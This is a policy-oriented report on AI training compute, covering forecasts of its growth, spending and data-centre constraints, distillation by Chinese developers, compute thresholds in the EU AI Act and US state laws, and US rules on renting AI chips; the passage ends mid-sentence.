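By October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, it matched the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, or roughly 2.4-fold in six and a half months, so Chinese developers repeating the leaders' work after that delay would have needed nearly half as much compute as the leaders were using by then. The documented difference is much wider. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run in 2026 used about a fiftieth of the compute that Grok 4 had used a year earlier.

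These are different models, and cybersecurity is only one field. Still, Chinese developers seem to trail by less than their compute would suggest.

Export controls are a poor natural experiment because nobody can observe what the same companies would have built with unlimited chips. Chinese developers also had less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they might have trained smaller models anyway. Some chips were smuggled or rented abroad, so the limits were looser than ownership figures suggest. This extra compute may partly explain why the lag was small, but it does not change the estimates for individual training runs, which are calculated from parameter and token counts. More efficient methods explain DeepSeek-V3's results well, but for the 2026 models, distillation is as serious a possibility as efficiency.

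### Borrowing a leader's compute

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 compared two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning and distilled R1 into the other using about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1's help. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 47 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, and the distilled copy 72.6 per cent. An estimate of the distilled copy's training compute would omit all the compute DeepSeek had used to build R1.

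A lagging developer can distill a rival's model by sending it questions and training on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately included such answers when pretraining V3, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Distillation is unlikely to explain all of R1's ability. R1 most resembled OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so rivals could copy only its final answers and summaries of its reasoning.

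The more Chinese developers rely on distillation, the weaker their small lag is as evidence against the importance of compute. Some of their capability would then come from training runs in American data centres, and that capability would arrive more slowly if the leaders slowed down or blocked access.

If losing rented foreign chips halved a Chinese developer's training compute, a rough calculation using the Rosetta Stone slope implies a drop of about 2.8 ECI points, or two to three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A tenfold cut would set the developer back about eight months. The real delay could be longer, because the developer would also have less compute for the experiments that produce better methods and for serving the customers who help pay for the next model.

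## Forecasts of compute growth and its effect on capability

Forecasters project AI compute in two main ways. They can extend a past trend, which works only while the conditions behind it last. They can also estimate how much money, electricity and manufacturing capacity companies can obtain, and work out which will run short first. Many forecasts combine the two methods.

### The AI 2027 forecast

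In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research during 2027. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean forecast that compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year, based on growth in chip efficiency and chip production. Efficiency had been rising 1.35-fold a year, and Dean assumed this trend would continue. Dean expected production to be limited by advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers would roughly double their capacity for both each year, but more difficult designs would offset part of the gain, so production would grow 1.65-fold a year.

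The table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's count of chips sold since 2022. The last two counts assume that annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold.

| End of year | Dean's forecast, in H100e | Epoch AI's count, in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million (estimate) | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million on current growth |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 130 million on current growth |

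Dean's forecast for 2025 was only 10 per cent too low, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from a higher stock than Epoch AI later counted and expected it to grow 2.1-fold that year, but it grew 2.9-fold. Part of the difference in starting stock arises because Epoch AI's data omit chips from before 2022. The 2025 forecast was also an easy test because it looked only nine months ahead. At the current growth rate, the world would reach 100 million H100e in the autumn of 2027, a few months before Dean expected.

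Spending also rose faster than forecast. Dean expected AI data centres to cost $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but in May 2026 Epoch AI expected the annual rate of spending to approach $1 trillion that year.

Dean's forecasts were less accurate for some individual companies. Dean expected xAI to gain 1.3 million H100e in 2025, based on the company's announced spending of about $30 billion, but xAI ended the year with about 0.64 million in total. The forecast for the leading developer was much more accurate. Dean expected its share of world compute to grow 1.5-fold a year, and OpenAI's share grew almost 1.6-fold in 2025.

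### Money

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' cash capex would exceed their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters if the trend started from a different date. The projection assumed that both would keep growing as they had since the second quarter of 2023, when capex began rising about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow 23 per cent. At those rates, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises 38 per cent a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38).

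The projection was about right. Capex passed cash flow in the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash flow. Capex had not exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011.

Epoch AI's trends for single companies were less accurate. They implied that capex would exceed cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year. This had already happened at Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026 and at Meta in the third. However, results from a single quarter can be unrepresentative. A $5.2 billion EU fine and a build-up of TPU inventory also reduced Alphabet's third-quarter cash flow, according to Yicai.

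A company can keep building after its free cash flow turns negative. All five remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, and they can draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. They have less room to cut payments to shareholders, since they had already reduced share buybacks by 83 per cent, to $13.6 billion. Meta still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities in October, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) argues that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it. S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027, and their cash flow to recover only by 2029.

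Investors had not forced a slowdown by autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists an August case study of Anthropic that found financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity.

Even a complete halt in spending growth would take years to show fully in the stock of compute. Suppose the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026 and spending then stays flat while performance per dollar improves 30 per cent a year. By the earlier formula for stock growth:

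growth in 2027 = 1 + 1.3 × (1 − 1/2.6) ≈ 1.8

The stock would still grow 1.8-fold in 2027 and about 1.6-fold in 2028.

### Buildings, power and chips

Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, counting from the first land clearing or construction. When Epoch AI has no direct evidence of when a building began operating, it assumes operation began 150 days after the roof was finished, or later if cooling and power equipment is still missing.

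Forecasters get some warning from these building times, because most of the huge sites due by the end of 2027 are already under construction. By September 2026, Epoch AI's survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The largest planned sites below come from a list Epoch AI published in June 2026.

| Expected date | Site | Company | Planned capacity, in H100e |
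|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | User not listed | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |
| January 2028 | Stargate UAE | G42, for OpenAI | 2.0 million |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1.7 million |

These plans fall short of the recent trend. Colossus 2 had 1.5 million H100e in November 2026, and if the record kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would have about 6 million in January 2028. Under these plans, Hyperion would have 3.7 million. Companies may still enlarge their plans, as seems to have happened with Colossus 2, which was at only 1.1 million in the June list.

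The power capacity of the largest site at any given time has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, while compute has grown 3.3-fold a year. More efficient chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.4. Electricity would therefore become scarcer if chip efficiency improved more slowly, even with utilities adding power at the same rate.

Local opposition is another obstacle. It led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to press reports cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Cancelled projects over three years totalled $85 billion, a small sum compared with the more than $700 billion that four hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026 alone.

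The evidence on chip supply is mixed. EconoTimes reported component shortages at Intel, while Broadcom's chief executive worried more about installation. Dean expected silicon to become the bottleneck after 2027. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the capacity of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, so much of the capacity used for phones and other products could be switched to them. Once AI chips had taken most of that capacity, TSMC would have to build new factories, and Dean expected growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the compute produced annually would then grow only 1.7-fold a year.

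### The longest useful training run

Developers have also enlarged training runs by making them longer, which cannot continue indefinitely. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date. A longer run does more computation, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year and that chips' performance per dollar rises 1.35-fold. In a simple model, a run of d years is then worth:

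d × (3 × 1.35)^(−d)

This is highest when d is 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months (90 per cent interval 6 to 14 months). The best run would be shorter if methods improved faster, and would last under six months if they improved sixfold a year.

Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, which they could do by building clusters faster, joining several clusters together or adding new chips partway through a run.

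### Running out of other people's compute

Leading developers have been able to grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and asks how long they could keep this up. Suppose they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples:

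share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The developers would hold 40 per cent of the world's stock after 2.4 years and 80 per cent after 4.8. These dates depend heavily on how much faster the developers' compute grows than the world's stock. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year instead, the developers reach 80 per cent in 3.2 years. If their own growth also slows to threefold a year, they take almost five years to reach 40 per cent.

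In practice their growth would probably slow before they reached 80 per cent, because they would have to outbid Google's and Meta's advertising businesses for chips. OpenAI's plans imply a modest slowdown. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with about threefold in each of the previous two years.

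Once the developers can no longer raise their share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling each year, companies would have to roughly triple their annual spending, because each dollar buys only 30 to 50 per cent more compute than the year before. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output, annual spending would reach $7 trillion to $10 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Otherwise it expects compute to grow more slowly, but not to stop growing suddenly, since companies could still train new models on the chips they have.

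### From slower compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect capability. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months.

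Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of its methods, and methods improve through experiments, which also take compute:

growth in methods = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

Here λ is how strongly research responds to extra compute, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The researchers also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute. They conclude that the growth rates of time horizons and compute are proportional, since both had been steady. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic rate would halve, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen.

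To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, and a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each group. The evidence is limited because most horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

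The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a 50 per cent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone due one year after the slowdown arrives two years late, and one due three years after it arrives six years late. If the returns to compute also diminish, as they may be doing in the largest models, the delays would be longer.

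METR later found that time horizons grew two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others, which does not fit the assumption of steady growth. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. Doubling the horizon's logarithmic growth rate through compute alone would therefore have required compute to grow about 11-fold (3.3²) a year. OpenAI's total compute grew at most about 4.5-fold in 2025, so compute alone is unlikely to explain the acceleration.

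This weakens the seven-year figure more than the reasoning behind it. If horizons double twice as fast, models reach one-month tasks at 50 per cent success around the end of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The delay at 80 per cent success would also shrink. A slowdown in 2028 would then mainly delay progress on longer tasks.

### When AI does the research

The main argument against these forecasts is that AI systems could improve methods quickly enough to raise capability even while compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because it assumes that only experimental compute limits research. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model and find that halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But they assume that the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, and the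 number of AI systems doing research could grow far faster.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful AI would have to be for its progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. Historically, methods have improved about threefold a year while research inputs also grew about threefold, so they take the return to research as 1. By their estimate, each 2.7-fold improvement in methods adds 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. Progress would then sustain itself if:

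1 × 6.5 × research gain per ECI point > 1

The threshold is a gain in research productivity of about 15 per cent per ECI point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of roughly 16 ECI points since early 2025. That works out to about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain. The threshold is also uncertain, and would be about 25 per cent under the Rosetta Stone's smaller estimate of how much compute adds to capability.

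However, AI seems to be becoming more useful in research. In a test of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

OpenAI's figure also supports the reply that AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If they produce ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Attempts to measure how far research labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

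Scale-dependent progress would impose a further limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case, in which A is the quality of methods and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better methods raise capability only until A equals T. After that, even a brilliant automated laboratory would make no progress without more training compute. Real methods are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but the largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured grew with compute. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with better methods, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of 8 per cent.

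## Laws that use training compute as a threshold

Several governments have laws that impose duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute. These thresholds stay fixed until amended, while the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to single out the models most likely to cause large-scale harm, but nobody can measure a model's dangers before it exists. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute gives governments something they can act on, because it has four useful properties:

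- It is detectable. Large training runs need thousands of chips in one cluster and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 145 megawatts, which is hard to hide.
- It is excludable. A government can stop someone from getting a chip much more easily than it can stop them from copying data, an algorithm or a trained model.
- It is quantifiable. Developers can count operations and report them, and others can check the figure.
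- It comes from a concentrated supply chain. A few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

Export controls depend mostly on being able to deny people access to compute and on the concentrated supply chain. A training threshold requires compute to be measurable, and being able to detect compute helps officials find developers who fail to report.

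Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a developer can estimate compute before training begins. A model's abilities can't be tested until it has been trained, and its number of users is unknown until release. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a threshold exempts most small developers. At 40 per cent utilisation and a rental price of $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million.

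### The thresholds and their duties

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Notify the government of training, report security measures and safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
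| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety information, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). GPT-3 would have passed that threshold in 2020. The heavier duties in the table apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

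Article 51 of the EU AI Act classes a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers can contest this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

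A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, estimates that developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run starts that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission could therefore receive a notice before there is a model to test.

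These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A 2026 amendment to the Act delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule (National Law Review).

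President Biden's order of October 2023 mainly required developers to give the government information. They had to report planned or ongoing training runs above 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a lower threshold of 10²³. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Another Biden rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, used 10²⁶ operations to decide which models fell under export controls. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

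State law still uses the 10²⁶ threshold. California's SB 53 counts the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. These larger companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

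### How growth uses up a margin

If the largest training run is still below a threshold, the time until one reaches it is:

months = 12 × ln(threshold ÷ largest run) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold margin lasts 17 months. The 90 per cent interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a range of 15 to 20 months.

The American order set its threshold at less than ten times the training compute of the largest known model. That model, GPT-4, had taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Biden signed the order, so the formula gives just under a year until a model reached the threshold. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released 16 months after the order. GPT-4.5, which probably finished training in September 2024, may have passed the threshold sooner. Its estimated chips and training time imply at least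 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI's list of large models from 2025 gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure whether OpenAI's largest model of early 2025 exceeded the American threshold.

GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra were already above the EU's threshold when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, with Gemini at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues think the number was probably meant to capture models as capable as the best of that time. If that was the aim, the problem is that many other models have since passed the threshold too.

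Hardware has also made the threshold much easier to reach. A cluster the size of Colossus 2 (1.5 million H100e) could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under five hours and 10²⁶ in about two days at 40 per cent utilisation.

### How many models the thresholds cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data on notable models to forecast how many will pass each threshold. The cumulative figures below are counts up to 2024 and median forecasts with 90 per cent intervals for later years.

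| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning assume that the total compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. They expect 40 per cent of it to go into training released models, falling to 30 per cent in 2027, and then divide that share among models of different sizes. In past data, each tenfold band of model size received about ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band contained about the same number of models.

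This pattern explains why the number of covered models grows faster each year. The forecast includes about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. A law therefore covers about 15 new models a year when the largest is ten times above the threshold, and about 45 when it is a thousand times above, because that gap spans three tenfold ranges. The forecast for 2028 is close to the second case, with 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

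In April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10²⁵ and two had passed 10²⁶. By mid-year, Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10²⁵, which is consistent with the forecast of 45 by December. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method but reached similar numbers for the near future, with about 10 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. The two forecasts then diverge, with Epoch AI expecting 80 by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 47. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 ranges from about 60 models if investment stalls to more than 500 if it booms.

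These figures differ from the number of models the law covers. Some Chinese models are never offered in Europe, so the EU Act does not apply to them. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because they share a base, but a regulator could count them as two. Both forecasts also omit models that never became notable, although this matters less near the frontier.

The number of companies has grown more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company can reuse much of its safety framework and many of its tests for each new model, so five times as many models need not mean five times as much work for the company or its regulator.

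### Models that a threshold misses

A threshold can also miss capable models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold, so the law presumed systemic risk only for Llama. Yet V3 did better on most of DeepSeek's tests. OpenAI's o3-mini may be a similar case. Epoch AI thinks its training compute was probably below 10²⁵ FLOP because the model was small, but it far outscored GPT-4.5 in mathematics.

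Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, concluded in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her judgement that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper lists three ways a model can become more capable without much more training compute: distillation, fine-tuning and heavier use of inference.

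Inference compute is the hardest thing for a training threshold to handle. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below the threshold could match one above it if users gave it enough compute to work on each problem. A law could count inference compute too, but then the same model might be covered for one customer and exempt for another. Adding inference compute also has limits, since a model of GPT-4's ability given 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it unless researchers first found ways to use it.

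Distillation makes it difficult to decide whose compute to count. The EU Act's preamble includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, but generating data takes relatively little compute. Even if each of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 were 10,000 tokens long, producing them would have taken about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. Nearly all the compute that a distilled model gains from the larger model was used to train that larger model. New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if distilling them cost more than $5 million in compute.

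Reinforcement learning is easier to include, because the developer performs it before release and can count the operations. Heim and Koessler nevertheless advised regulators to count only pretraining. In 2024 later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and at most 14 per cent in the large models that they knew of. Their advice is now outdated. DeepSeek-R1 used about 20 per cent of its compute for later training, according to Erben and colleagues, including Heim, who recommend counting everything that directly changes the parameters of the released model.

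The choice of which compute to count can decide whether the law applies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 per cent below the EU threshold. The model would fall just below the threshold under Heim and Koessler's rule, but the reinforcement learning that followed could easily push it over under the Act's broader definition. This gap is also far smaller than the error in many estimates. Calculations from hardware and from parameters usually agree, but can differ by as much as a factor of two.

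Another gap could arise when one company modifies another's model. Under the EU guidelines, the second company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore exempt, but a company could also use up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 16 times the systemic-risk threshold, to modify a model of Grok 4's size without taking on those duties.

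### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They reply to Hooker that a threshold should only be used to select models for closer scrutiny. Crossing it would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. They add that any precaution imposed because of compute alone should be removable if it proves unnecessary.

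Using a compute threshold only to select models for closer review is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, provided the initial check places little burden on developers. Biden's order fitted this approach well. The EU Act fits it less well, because the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must meet the full set of duties, including risk reduction and cybersecurity, unless it successfully contests the model's status.

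The reply is weaker for models that the filter misses, because they never reach the tests. Heim and Koessler leave some of them to other laws, such as rules on particular uses. The EU can also designate such a model after an alert from its scientific panel or on its own initiative, but someone has to notice the model first. SB 53 gives California's regulators no comparable power.

Heim and Koessler also defend compute thresholds on the grounds that developers cannot easily evade them, because using less compute generally makes a model less capable. This is true for a developer whose methods are fixed, but the argument is weaker for one that can distil a rival's model. Better methods also let later developers reach old capability levels with compute below the threshold, even if they are not trying to evade it.

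Compute thresholds have so far covered the leading companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all had models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. The thresholds are most likely to miss models from companies that trail the leaders but train efficiently, and from developers that build on other companies' work.

### Raising or lowering the number

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. To follow the frontier, it has to rise about fivefold a year, but to mark a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as methods improve, by about threefold a year on Epoch AI's assumption. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, the threshold three years later would be 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the first aim, more than 3,000 times the roughly 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP under the second, which is close to GPT-3's training compute.

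The EU Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. It does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because less wealthy developers can then train models that the law covers.

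Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year to keep up with the frontier, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On Epoch AI's 2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶, though eight other models have no numerical estimate. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many older models.

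A threshold could also move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known run. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The rule depends on knowing the largest run, which has become difficult. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, but if an undisclosed run had kept up with the fivefold trend until July 2026, the threshold based on that run would be 2.5 × 10²⁶. Developers could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and smaller companies would find it harder to predict whether a planned model would be covered.

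The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and it has had political support for doing so. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral, a French developer, had two models on Epoch AI's list, and both would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states on it in September 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began.

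California's threshold is newer and closer to the compute used to train frontier models, but the state's regulators cannot change it themselves. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

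## Rules on renting AI chips and how they are enforced

Compute thresholds rely on developers to report their own training runs. Cloud providers could check those reports against their rental records, but few governments have asked them to. The United States has tried to regulate chip rentals since 2021, first to catch hackers and later to stop Chinese companies from renting hardware they could not freely buy.

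### Why export law missed renting

Export law was written for goods that cross borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, can require a licence when someone ships a chip abroad, sends it on to a third country or transfers it to someone else within a foreign country. Renting out a chip involves none of these steps, because the customer receives only a login.

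Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre is, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese company therefore could not buy 1,000 H100s for a building in Malaysia without a licence. But a Malaysian company could buy them and rent all of them to the Chinese company, because the chips' owner and location were both permitted and only data went to China.

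The exemption was never complete. According to the Compute Law Blog, BIS had warned that giving restricted users remote access could itself require a licence. Ordinary commercial renting remained mostly unrestricted.

### The order of 2021 and the KYC proposal

The first American attempt at rental rules targeted hackers who rented US servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could trace them. *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. Cloud providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and record each customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment and internet addresses.

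The 180-day deadline passed in July 2021. The department asked for public comments that September, received 21, and published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024, two and a half years late.

President Biden's 2023 order had already added AI to the task of regulating foreign use of US cloud services. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks.

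In March 2025, more than four years after the original 2021 order, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the AI reporting duty but left the 2021 order in place.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the bills in Congress

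BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled exports of some closed models' parameters. For certain shipments, the buyer had to promise not to transfer or rent the chips outside a list of 18 places, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

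Buyers of very large amounts had to file that promise with BIS before the first shipment. The cut-off was 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that export rules use:

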